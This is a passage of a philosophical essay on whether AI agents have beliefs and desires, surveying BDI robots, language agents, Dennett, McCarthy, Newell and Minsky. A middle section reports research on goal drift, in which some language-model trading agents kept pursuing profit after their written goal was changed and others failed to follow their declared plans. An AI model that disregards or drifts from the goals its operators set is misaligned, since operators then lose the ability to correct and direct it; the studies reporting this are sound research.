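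Storing beliefs and goals explicitly also causes weaknesses. People have to write the plans and decide which facts the robot can represent, so it cannot handle situations that nobody thought of. A belief stays in the store until something removes it, even if it has become false. Changing one belief can also require changing others. If the charger moves to the end of the corridor, the robot's estimates of how long each round takes and how many parcels it can carry on one charge may also be wrong. Working out all such consequences can take a long time, but a program that does not do so will hold inconsistent beliefs.

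An inspector also relies on the labels. The program would work just as well if "charger" were replaced with "canteen" everywhere. A technician who reads "the charger is beside the lift" trusts that the program uses the entry as its words suggest. In a BDI agent, she can check this by reading the code.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in English

Since about 2023, developers have built agents with a similar layout around a language model. The memories, plans and goals are ordinary text, and the language model generates and filters options, which removes much of the need for hand-written plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take as their main example the agents that Joon Park and his colleagues placed in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and goals. The program adds what the agent observes to a long list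 of sentences called the memory stream. The language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One agent's starting text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini want to show that such agents may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. They first try to show that the agents have beliefs and desires, going through the main theories of belief and desire in turn.

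The least demanding theories define beliefs and desires by what an agent is disposed to do. Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The party planner seems to fit both definitions. Interpretationists also ascribe beliefs and desires to it, because little connects its conversations without the goal of a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also apply Fodor's conditions, which ought to be harder to meet. He required states that can be true or false or otherwise assessed for their meaning, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Sentences in the memory stream have meanings and influence what the agent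 does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents satisfy the language-of-thought hypothesis, since "their language of thought is English".

They admit some exceptions. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so on his theory an agent without consciousness would be a borderline believer at best. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent without feelings has no desires. Theories that define belief by the detailed workings of human psychology may also exclude language agents, because these agents are built so differently from humans.

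Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also add a condition of their own to avoid ascribing beliefs to puppets. A marionette's behavior can be as complex as you like, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They suggest that this is why the marionette has no beliefs, and they say the same of characters in a novel, whose author works out what each would do. The developers of Smallville do not decide each move of the party planner, so they are not its puppeteers. The language model is harder to classify, because it receives a character's history and writes what the character does next, much as a novelist does. If the model itself has beliefs about what the character would do, the condition seems to count against the agent having beliefs. Someone who wants to keep the condition and still conclude that the agent has beliefs would have to say that the model has no such beliefs or that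 it is part of the agent.

The argument from Fodor's theory has a more general gap. Any text that a language model receives can affect its output, so a stored sentence can easily have causal powers. But Fodor's theory also requires the system to use the sentences in the belief box differently from those in the desire box. The BDI robot's code ensures this by reading the two stores differently. In a language agent, all the text goes into the same network, and the heading "goals" is just more text, so experiments are needed to find out whether the agent uses the sentences under it as goals.

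### Whether the written goal drives the behaviour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how long agents keep to a goal that they have in writing. They called a gradual departure from it *goal drift*. Each agent managed the shares of a fictional firm, Apex Capital, in a simulation where one step was a quarter of a year. Its goal stood in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a language model receives before anything else. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each share served one goal or the other. The drift score compares two shares of the available budget:

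drift = (share invested in line with the goal, without pressure) − (share invested in line with the goal, in the test)

An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into the right companies when left alone and 60 per cent in the test scored 0.2. An agent that put in a larger share during the test scored zero. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and repeated each test with 20 different random starting points.

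In one test, the agents received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal for 30 steps, but no instruction to change. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, final scores lay between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's only goal and instructed it to ignore emissions, almost removed the drift. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human manager told to maximise profit might also respond to worried letters from stakeholders. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Developers train these qualities into the models, so the written goal may have been competing with unwritten goals from training.

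Another test is harder to explain in that way. The agents' long-term goal was to cut emissions, but they first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain condition. They had the stronger prompt and an instruction to sell the high-emission shares after the switch back. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), though in the hardest condition it was slow to sell some of the old ones. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end what their goal was, the answers tended to match the drift. GPT-4o mini named a goal at odds with the original in a large majority of runs.

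They then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the first phase with filler of the same length produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the system prompt was not enough to explain it. But when they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of such responses. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the record of past actions, which a designer would class as memory, was working partly as a goal. In a BDI program, that could happen only if a programmer had written code that caused it.

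Newer models drift less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it on seven more recent models and variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the written goal. Most models recovered well in a second setting, where agents decided the order of patients in a hospital emergency room queue, so this kind of drift evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

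Menon and colleagues also edited the goals of language agents, much as a technician changes an entry in the BDI robot. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profit to minimising emissions and let the same model continue for 10 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before answering. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the change or disregarded it.

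This is good evidence that the sentence worked as a goal for the models that switched. For the two that did not, the sentence about emissions is hard to count as a desire on any theory that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss. It fails Stalnaker's test because the agent was not disposed to bring about lower emissions, and Fodor's because nothing used the sentence as a desire. An interpretationist can simply say that the agent still wanted profit, but someone who holds the component view has to find the state that carried this content. The goal in the system prompt no longer mentioned profit, so the state must have been in the record of earlier steps or inside the network.

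### Plans that agents write and do not follow

Intentions can be tested in the same way, since many language agents write a plan before they start. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave three models tasks in four settings, including websites and software repair. The model wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it acted one step at a time. A run counted as following the plan if the model carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. The share of runs that followed the plan ranged from 12 per cent, for Gemma-4-26B on software repair, to 68 per cent, for DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks. For plans of more than ten steps, it was never above a third, though some of these figures rest on few runs. The measure is strict, and an agent that drops a step after learning something new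 may be reconsidering sensibly, as a BDI agent should, but this is a less likely explanation for such a steep decline as plans get longer.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plans supplied by the developer. They analysed 21,120 runs in which agents repaired real software faults under eight versions of a plan. The standard version was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch it and check the patch. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training. Even when the plan put the patch before the test, the agent using Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Like the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early, this habit was not written in any text that a person could inspect. Yet the plan helped even the agent that followed it least closely, which was built on DeepSeek-R1 and solved far fewer problems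 without it. A text can evidently improve an agent's behaviour without functioning as an intention, so the fact that it has an effect does not show which attitude it is, if any.

Developers have tried to make agents follow their written plans more reliably. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a second agent, trained to notice when the first is drifting from its goal and correct it while it works. Drift is hard to notice because each step away from the goal can look plausible by itself. Oota and colleagues returned to a design closer to the BDI loop, in which the model wrote the plan but an ordinary program controlled the order of execution. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. Better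 adherence to plans may not explain all of the gain on household tasks, since the best method there was to carry out several candidate plans and keep the most promising result.

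## The case that beliefs and desires are ascribed from behaviour

The trading agents that kept pursuing profit after somebody changed their written goal are easier to predict from their record of trades than from their system prompt. An observer who says that such an agent still wants profit is taking what the American philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and expecting it to act as such an agent would. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) claimed that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably, over a wide range of cases, is a believer in the fullest sense. On his view, the system's internal workings explain why the method works, but they don't have to meet any further condition for the beliefs to be real.

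### Predicting the delivery robot

Dennett compared the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, so almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. A passer-by in the office knows too little about the delivery robot to use either stance, but she can still take the intentional stance, which has four steps.

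1. She decides to treat the robot as a rational agent.
2. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's rule is to ascribe every truth that bears on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The robot has a battery gauge and has charged beside the lift every day for a month, so she ascribes the beliefs that its battery is low and that the charger is beside the lift. She ascribes no belief about the number of ceiling tiles.
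3. She works out what it ought to want. With people, Dennett starts from basic desires such as survival, food and comfort, and adds whatever they believe to be the best means to their ends. The robot ought to want its parcels delivered and its battery charged, so it ought to want to reach the charger.
4. She predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs, and so expects it to turn towards the lift.

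The second and third steps depend on each other, because the observer can't tell which truths matter to the robot without some idea of what it wants. False beliefs need a separate explanation. Dennett thought they normally come from true ones, as when a man believes something false because he knows that a clever and well-meaning friend told him so.

After the caretaker moves the charger, the observer should ascribe a false belief about the charger's location to the list-based robot and a true one to the robot that follows the beacon. To do so, she has to know what each robot can sense. The intentional stance ignores most of how a machine is built, but an observer who ignored all of it would often ascribe the wrong beliefs.

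The intentional stance also gives coarse predictions. Dennett says that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, and an observer using the stance can identify those few but not always which one the player will choose. He regarded this as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details can be right even when the observer knows little about them.

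Dennett's explanation for why beliefs and desires seem so much like sentences stored in the head was that language forces people to be more exact than their attitudes are. He imagined a customer who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter how many he wants. If the customer had to name a number, he would acquire a new desire for exactly that many beans. Dennett accepted that people sometimes believe or want a particular sentence to be true, but he thought these were special cases and a poor model for other beliefs and desires.

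### Why Dennett thought the patterns were real

If ascribing beliefs is a way of making predictions, a cleverer observer might have no use for it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick put this to Dennett with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to people than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. The story raises the question of whether people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't predict their behaviour from physics.

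Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a pattern in human behaviour that is there whether or not anyone looks for it. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. Countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who did not see what these movements had in common would have missed the pattern.

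Dennett needed a clearer account of what makes a pattern real, and in *Real Patterns* (1991) he took one from the mathematics of data compression. He printed six pictures, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program drew five black bars on a white ground in each picture and then changed some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. When few dots are out of place, it is shorter to say "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions saves space only if there are fewer than about ninety, though a more efficient code could handle more. On Dennett's definition, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

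The definition also explains why he did not count a lectern as a believer. Everyone already knows that a lectern will stay put, so saying that it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there makes no prediction shorter or easier.

Dennett extended the argument from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer out of such cells, and it could run a chess program. An observer could predict what this configuration would do by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she recognised it as a chess player, she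 could instead predict its next move by working out the best move for White. She might be wrong, since the program might play badly or a stray group of cells might drift in and break it, but she would have far less calculation to do.

McCarthy had already used the same toy world to argue that this need does not come from ignorance of physics. He imagined robots built inside it that know its one law and its starting state. Their simulations of the world would run slower than the world itself, so they could never catch up with the present. To deal with each other, the robots would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to one another.

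Dennett called his position "mild realism" and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but calculations that use it come out right. He contrasted this with astrology. Astrologers also find patterns in human affairs, but they can't use them to make reliable predictions. An observer can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

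Dennett also denied that his view deprived beliefs of causal power. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the best explanation is that more passers-by in New York come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's lettering would make much less difference than changing its meaning. For Dennett, a difference that reliably changes what happens is a cause. This supports explanations such as "she took the stairs because she believed the lift was broken". It helps less when either of two reasons would have been enough, because his view allows that there may be no fact about which one she acted on.

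Dennett and Fodor disagree about what produces the pattern. Fodor thought that inner sentences produce the order in people's behaviour, and that slips and distractions blur it, much as random dots blurred the printed bars. Dennett made another set of bars with a program that scattered dots more thickly around five positions, then repeatedly placed a small window at random and gave every dot in it the majority colour. The edges sharpened until bars formed, although no step in the process drew a bar. Many small processes in the brain might likewise produce roughly rational behaviour without an inner sentence for each belief. The pictures show only that this is possible, and Dennett did not claim to have refuted Fodor. In 1981 he even expected some loose version of the language of thought to be correct, because nobody had thought of another way for a finite brain to cope with so many different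 situations.

Dennett's realism is more limited than Fodor's. Two observers might each find a pattern in the same woman's behaviour and predict her well for years, yet disagree about what she believes in some important case. Dennett held that there may then be no deeper fact that settles who is right. In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, Dennett (1991) found the same dispute in Fodor's discussion of frogs, which snap at flies and also at other small dark things. According to Dennett, Fodor has to allow that a frog might really believe one thing even if everything known about its life favoured ascribing a different belief, which Dennett thought impossible. In the list-based robot, Fodor's further fact would be an entry in the store, but it is much harder to say what it would be in the frog.

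### The chess program and its queen

In a review of Fodor's first book on the language of thought, reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls the designer of one chess program telling him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen round the board. Yet none of the program's explicit representations, such as those of positions and possible moves, had that content. Dennett saw no reason to expect people's beliefs to correspond any more directly to what goes on in their brains.

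Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* by distinguishing the rules a system follows from the representations it works on. A chess program compares positions, and he thought these must be represented explicitly, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare. A rule can also be represented, if looking it up is one of the program's steps, or it can be built into the way the program runs. Some rules must be built in, because a system that had to read every rule before following it would need another rule for applying the first, and so on without end. Since the thought about the queen is never a step in the program's reasoning, Fodor's theory does not require the program to contain it.

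This is a good defence of Fodor's claim about mental processes, and Dennett's program fits that claim rather well because it works out its moves from stored positions. However, the reply does not settle whether the designer's remark was true. If it was, the program has a belief that is not one of its components, and people could have many more such beliefs. If it was false, Fodor needs to explain why an ascription that predicts the program's play so well is mistaken.

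There is some reason, independent of inner sentences, to call the ascription false or at least exaggerated. Someone who thinks the queen should come out early will normally do more than bring it out. She may also recommend the move to a beginner, expect it from a strong opponent, and reconsider it after losing several games that way. If the program does none of this, the ascription correctly predicts one habit but leads to several wrong predictions. McCarthy made a similar complaint about the chess programs that Dennett had discussed in 1971. He thought they had beliefs about particular positions but hardly any general beliefs about chess, and he blamed this lack for many of their weaknesses. He similarly distinguished using a law of logic from believing it.

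The example therefore establishes less than Dennett wanted, because an ascription theorist can also decline to call the habit a belief. A richer example might establish more. If a system brought its queen out early, advised others to do so and gave the practice up when it failed, most people would say it had believed in the practice, without first searching it for a stored sentence. Fodor would expect a search to find one, but that is a claim about how such systems work, and we cannot settle it by examining the meaning of the word "belief".

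### What McCarthy wanted from an ascription

Dennett argued that one may ascribe beliefs to machines. McCarthy agreed, but was more interested in which beliefs to ascribe to which machine. He thought an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. It can help even someone who has a program's complete listing, because they may not know what state the program is in, and simulating it and its surroundings might take a billion times too long. McCarthy gave the example of a shared computer that will not run a user's program. Perhaps it believes that the user has used up his quota, or that it has only just run his program. A technician can often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally.

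McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be all right, but no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heating is on. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat and said that he chose the example partly to provoke. The ascription still has some use, because thermostats that measure temperature in different ways can share the same three beliefs. When the upstairs of his own house was too hot, he wondered which of its thermostats had a false belief, but found that neither did and that a valve was stuck.

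Dennett thought that even three beliefs about a room were too many to ascribe to a thermostat. It has no concept of heat, and if someone connected it to a water tank, the same inner states would regulate the water level. But if it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would be very hard to find anything else that its states could be about. Dennett concluded that his test, though based only on behaviour, strongly constrains a believer's inner organisation, because a simple mechanism could not produce such varied behaviour.

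### Two kinds of definition

McCarthy thought that philosophers had trouble defining mental states because their methods of definition were too weak, and he proposed two new ones. The first is definition *relative to an approximate theory*. Suppose a theory describes part of the world by three quantities x, y and z, and says that a fourth, u, depends on them:

u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

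If x, y and z are all 1 now, the theory makes it true that u would be 5 if x were 2, because it lets x change while y and z stay the same. In the real world, whatever changed x might also have changed y. McCarthy compared this with two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he kept his knees straight or because he put his weight on the wrong ski. After watching a film of the fall they agree, which is possible because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight vary separately.

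He thought that many mental concepts work like this. A machine's action is deliberate if the machine would not have done it had its intentions been different. This makes sense in a theory where intentions can be changed on their own, though there may be no single corresponding change in the machine's circuits. We can say that the delivery robot would have gone on to room 12 if it had not believed that its battery was low. In the list-based robot, a technician can make that change by editing an entry. In the neural network, there may be no way to change this belief alone, yet the statement can still be correct within the theory that people use to predict the robot. Defenders of the ascription view can use this to answer the demand for a separate cause behind each action, although a defender of stored states will say that the causes are then separate only in the theory, not in the robot.

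McCarthy called his second method *second-order structural definition*. If an engineer knows a machine well, she can write a rule B(s, p) that gives, for any state s of the machine and any sentence p, whether the machine believes p in that state. For the thermostat, such a rule has only a few lines. McCarthy thought it impossible to write one rule of this kind for all machines. What one can define is when a proposed rule is a good one:

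β(W, M, B): rule B is a good account of the beliefs of machine M in world W

The Greek letter β (beta) stands for a list of standards, which he left rather vague.

- The beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of them, and they should be as consistent as possible.
- They should change for good reasons, such as an observation, a message or an inference, and not too quickly.
- As far as possible, the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and changes in its inner state should count as changes in belief.
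- If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless one of its goals involves lying.
- Of two rules that explain equally much, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better. For this reason, a stone gets none.

For McCarthy, a machine believes p in state s if every reasonably good rule for ascribing beliefs gives that result. He compared this to breaking a cipher. A code-breaker never proves that her solution is the only one, but unless the message is very short, she almost never finds a second that also makes sense. McCarthy expected the same of beliefs, so he was more optimistic than Dennett that only one ascription would fit.

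These definitions are structural because they concern the machine's inner states. McCarthy objected to purely behavioural definitions because a belief need not show in what you do. You may think somebody is stupid but be too polite to show it. He also imagined a strict behaviourist who could make no progress in understanding a computer until she assumed that it had a memory, an arithmetic unit and other parts she couldn't see.

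McCarthy regarded what he called an argument from design as decisive for AI. Programmers build certain mental qualities into a program's structure to make it behave in a particular way. They could have got the same behaviour in other ways, and the program sometimes does not behave as they intended, so the quality they built in cannot be the same thing as the behaviour. The argument rules out a simple translation of belief into behaviour, but it does not show that a machine built in one of the other ways lacks beliefs, and McCarthy did not think so. The sentences in his rule B belong to the observer's language, and a dog or a thermostat need not contain any. But if a program does reason from stored sentences, he hoped that his standards would favour those sentences as its beliefs, and said it would be somewhat embarrassing if a quite different set met the standards equally well.

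### Knowledge without stored sentences

In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, offered engineers a way to combine ascribed knowledge with built representations. Engineers already describe a computer at several levels, including its circuits, logic gates and program, and at each level they can ignore the details below. Newell proposed a level above the program, where the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and knowledge. The only law at this level is the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. He defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from this principle.

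That is very close to Dennett's fourth step, and Newell acknowledged the similarity. But he thought that a physical system needs symbols at the level below to make its knowledge available, and that retrieving or deriving anything from them takes time. A knowledge-level description is therefore only approximately right. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a player who knew everything that follows from the rules would never make a mistake, but real players don't have time to work all of it out.

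In the mid-1980s, the computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling showed that an engineer could keep the description in terms of knowledge and leave the stored sentences out. They called their machines *situated automata*. Their definition of information does not mention symbols at all:

A machine in state v carries the information that p if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state v.

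What counts as possible depends on how the machine works and on its surroundings. Suppose the delivery robot has a switch that closes only when the battery is below 20 per cent. The closed switch then carries the information that the battery is below 20 per cent, and also that it is below 30 per cent, without anyone storing the second fact or the robot deriving it. A second switch might change position each time the robot passes the lift, and so track which side of the lift the robot is on, even when the robot senses nothing there.

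The designer first writes sentences stating what the sensor readings mean, what she assumes about the building, such as that the charger is beside the lift, and what the robot should achieve. Rosenschein and Kaelbling wrote programs that turn such descriptions into circuits. Part of the robot's circuit might be a gate that turns the wheels west when the first switch is closed and the second shows that the robot is east of the lift. The robot does not store the designer's sentences. Each of its steps takes a short, fixed time, so it never has to wait for a theorem prover to find a proof.

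The first switch in such a robot surely counts as a representation, since it is a distinct state with a content that the wheels' circuit uses. But no part of the robot represents that the charger is beside the lift. That fact affected which gates the designer's program chose, and now shows only in how they are connected. Fodor could call it a rule, as he did with the queen, but the robot would still rely on that fact every time it drove to charge.

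One drawback of the definition as an account of belief is that a state can't carry false information, because p has to be true whenever the state occurs. If the caretaker might move the charger, then no state of the robot carries the information that the charger is beside the lift. The designer can decide to treat the charger as fixed, but if it then moves, the theory can't describe the robot's mistake, whereas an observer who takes the intentional stance can say that the robot has a false belief. The definition is also too broad. If the charger really is fixed, every state of every object in the building, including a door handle, carries the information about where the charger is. To distinguish the robot from the door handle, one has to add that the robot uses the information to get what it wants.

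### Agents that are not rational

All these methods assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked this assumption in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981). Psychologists had found that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most choose the E, often together with the 4, but leave out the 7, although a vowel on its back would break the rule.

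Stich argued that Dennett had two possible responses, both bad. If having beliefs requires full rationality, people do not have any. If it requires less, Dennett has to say how much less, and it is hard to see how he could do that except by listing the mistakes people actually make. Stich thought we ascribe beliefs more simply, by asking what we would believe in the other person's place. This lets us expect the mistakes we would make ourselves.

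Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, also published in 1981, that he had never taken rationality to mean believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. As he put it in *True Believers*, an observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the case requires. He also thought Stich's method depended on assuming rationality, because people who ask what they would believe in someone's place mostly end up asking what it would be right to believe.

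Dennett's main answer used the example of a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. The boy may have thought that 12 from 25 leaves 11, that the coins in his hand came to 13 cents, or that the price was 14. But if he can subtract, knows his coins and remembers the price on his sign, none of these fits with the rest of what he believes. Dennett held that there may be no fact about exactly what the boy believed at that moment. To explain the mistake, we have to turn to the design stance and find out how his counting went wrong.

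This is consistent, and it fits many momentary slips. It works less well for the card task, because people make that mistake in a regular way that an informed observer can predict. Stich's objection leaves the intentional stance useful but less self-sufficient. Dennett could treat such regular mistakes as part of the design of human reasoning, but the stance would then need help from psychology even with normal adults.

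Machines raise the same difficulty. A list-based robot may keep trying to dock with a bare wall. An agent that believed the charger was there would have begun to doubt it, and one that believed the charger had gone would stop trying, so the robot's behaviour fits neither belief. A technician who has read the code can predict what the robot will do next without deciding which it believes.

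## Minsky's society of mind and the case against separable beliefs

Marvin Minsky thought that people often behave in ways that fit no single belief. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described a mind as many simple processes with different methods and information. He saw no reason why these processes should produce a single opinion on every question.

The idea grew partly out of a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s, as Singh recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003). The robot used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. Building it took several years and hundreds of small programs, because no single method worked well alone. For example, the robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image without information about which objects were likely to be in view. Allen Newell had written in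 1962 that a problem-solving program should be "a single personality" that takes one context with it wherever it goes. Minsky and Papert came to think that ordinary seeing and grasping would overwhelm such a program.

### Subagents and K-lines

In Minsky's theory, a subagent is any part of a mental process that is simple enough to understand, about the size of a small routine in a computer program. Minsky called a group of subagents that can do things none of its members can do an *agency*. Subagents are too simple to understand each other's messages, so they mostly interact by switching each other on and off.

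*Partial Mental States*, a section of the book, turns this into a definition of a state of mind. Suppose each subagent is either active or quiet at any moment. A *total state* specifies which subagents are active and which are quiet. A *partial state* specifies only that certain subagents are active and leaves the others unspecified. A mind is therefore in exactly one total state at a time but in many partial states. Someone who listens to a friend while looking for the exit is in one partial state that involves language and another that involves vision. Partial states can also conflict. A person who tries to imagine a round square activates two sets of subagents that compete to control the same shape-describing subagents, and may end up imagining no definite shape.

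Most theories of memory hold that a person who learns something constructs a representation of it, stores it and later retrieves it. Minsky proposed an alternative in *K-Lines* (1979). A K-line, short for "knowledge-line", is a connection that attaches to whichever subagents are active when someone solves a problem or has a good idea. Activating the K-line later switches those subagents on again, producing a partial state much like the earlier one. In the book's section on the theory, also called *K-Lines*, Minsky compares this to listing the people who came to a successful party. He also borrows an image from Kenneth Haase, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will have red marks on it. Next time, you can take out all the red tools before you start. If you use a different colour for each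 kind of job, some tools will end up with several colours.

Suppose the delivery robot with competing routines had K-lines. After the caretaker moves the charger, the robot finds it at the far end of the corridor, and a K-line attaches to the routines active at the time, perhaps wall-following, slow driving and steering towards the beacon. The next time the battery is low, the K-line switches all three on and the robot reaches the charger sooner. The robot has learned something, but the K-line is hard to translate into a sentence about the charger. If the caretaker moves the charger again, the K-line becomes less useful but not false. Its effect also depends on what the three routines do, so improving the wall-following routine would change the effect of an old memory. And no operation on a K-line corresponds to putting "not" or "if" in front of a sentence.

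A defender of stored beliefs can still ask what activates the right K-line at the right moment. Haase's mechanic has to remember that red means "good for fixing bicycles", and that looks like an ordinary belief. On Minsky's account, other subagents must recognise the kind of job and activate the K-line without storing a sentence about what the K-line is for. This could work for familiar jobs, such as recharging when the voltage falls, but how it would work for a mechanic who has only read about which tools to use is less clear.

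### Why plain facts are the hard case

*Mental States and Dispositions*, another section of the book, argues that it is easier to explain how a mind could hold a mood than how it could hold a fact, the reverse of what philosophers usually think. A disposition may involve a very large number of subagents at once, and one K-line can attach to all of them and reactivate them later. If each subagent activated only a hundred others, activity could spread from one subagent to a million in three steps. A concertgoer can therefore easily recover how the concert felt, although describing the feeling would mean compressing all that activity into a few words. Minsky notes that a novice remembers the feeling of a concert, a good amateur remembers more of the melodies and harmonies, and only skilled musicians recall details of timbre and arrangement.

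Minsky finds it hard to explain how anyone understands "John has more candy than Mary". The listener has to keep track of who has more. Reactivating the subagents for John, Mary, candy and comparison would not be enough, because the same subagents would be active for "Mary has more candy than John". This is the problem of systematicity again. Singh explains that Minsky addressed it by adding K-lines called pronomes, which control short-term memories for particular roles in a situation, such as who performs an action or where it happens. With one memory for the person who has more and another for the person who has less, the society can tell the two sentences apart.

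That addition brings Minsky closer to Fodor than his account of memory suggests. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list roles that different people can fill as one of the properties that identify a language of thought. Minsky also let subagents differ in how they represent things, so a society could include one that works from a list of sentences. He can therefore accept that minds sometimes use sentence-like structures. He disagrees with the component view about whether a person's beliefs, in general, are stored items of this sort.

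### Who decides that there is more water

Minsky's most detailed example comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. *Piaget's Experiments* describes how Piaget showed children two short, wide jars with equal amounts of water, and the children agreed they were equal. While the children watched, he poured the water from one jar into a tall, thin jar, then asked which jar now had more. Younger children typically choose the tall jar, while older ones say the amounts are the same.

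In *Priorities*, Minsky starts with a child who has just three subagents for comparing amounts. Tall responds "more" to greater height, Thin responds "less" to a narrower shape, and Confined responds "the same" if nobody has added or removed anything. When the child looks at the tall jar, all three are active and give conflicting answers. The simplest way to settle the conflict is a fixed order of priority. Minsky suggests that younger children put Tall first, which is sensible because taller things usually are bigger.

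The older child has two more subagents that manage the first three. Minsky's *Papert's Principle* (1988), an extract from the book, credits this explanation to Papert. One manager, Appearance, passes on the answer of Tall or Thin if only one of them is active, but gives no answer if both are. The other, History, then decides on the basis of Confined. Minsky adds that grouping Tall with Confined would make matters worse.

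| Management | What happens with the tall, thin jar | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tall has priority over Thin and Confined | Tall decides | More |
| Tall and Thin grouped, Confined in reserve | Tall and Thin cancel out, and Confined decides | The same |
| Tall and Confined grouped, Thin in reserve | Tall and Confined cancel out, and Thin decides | Less |

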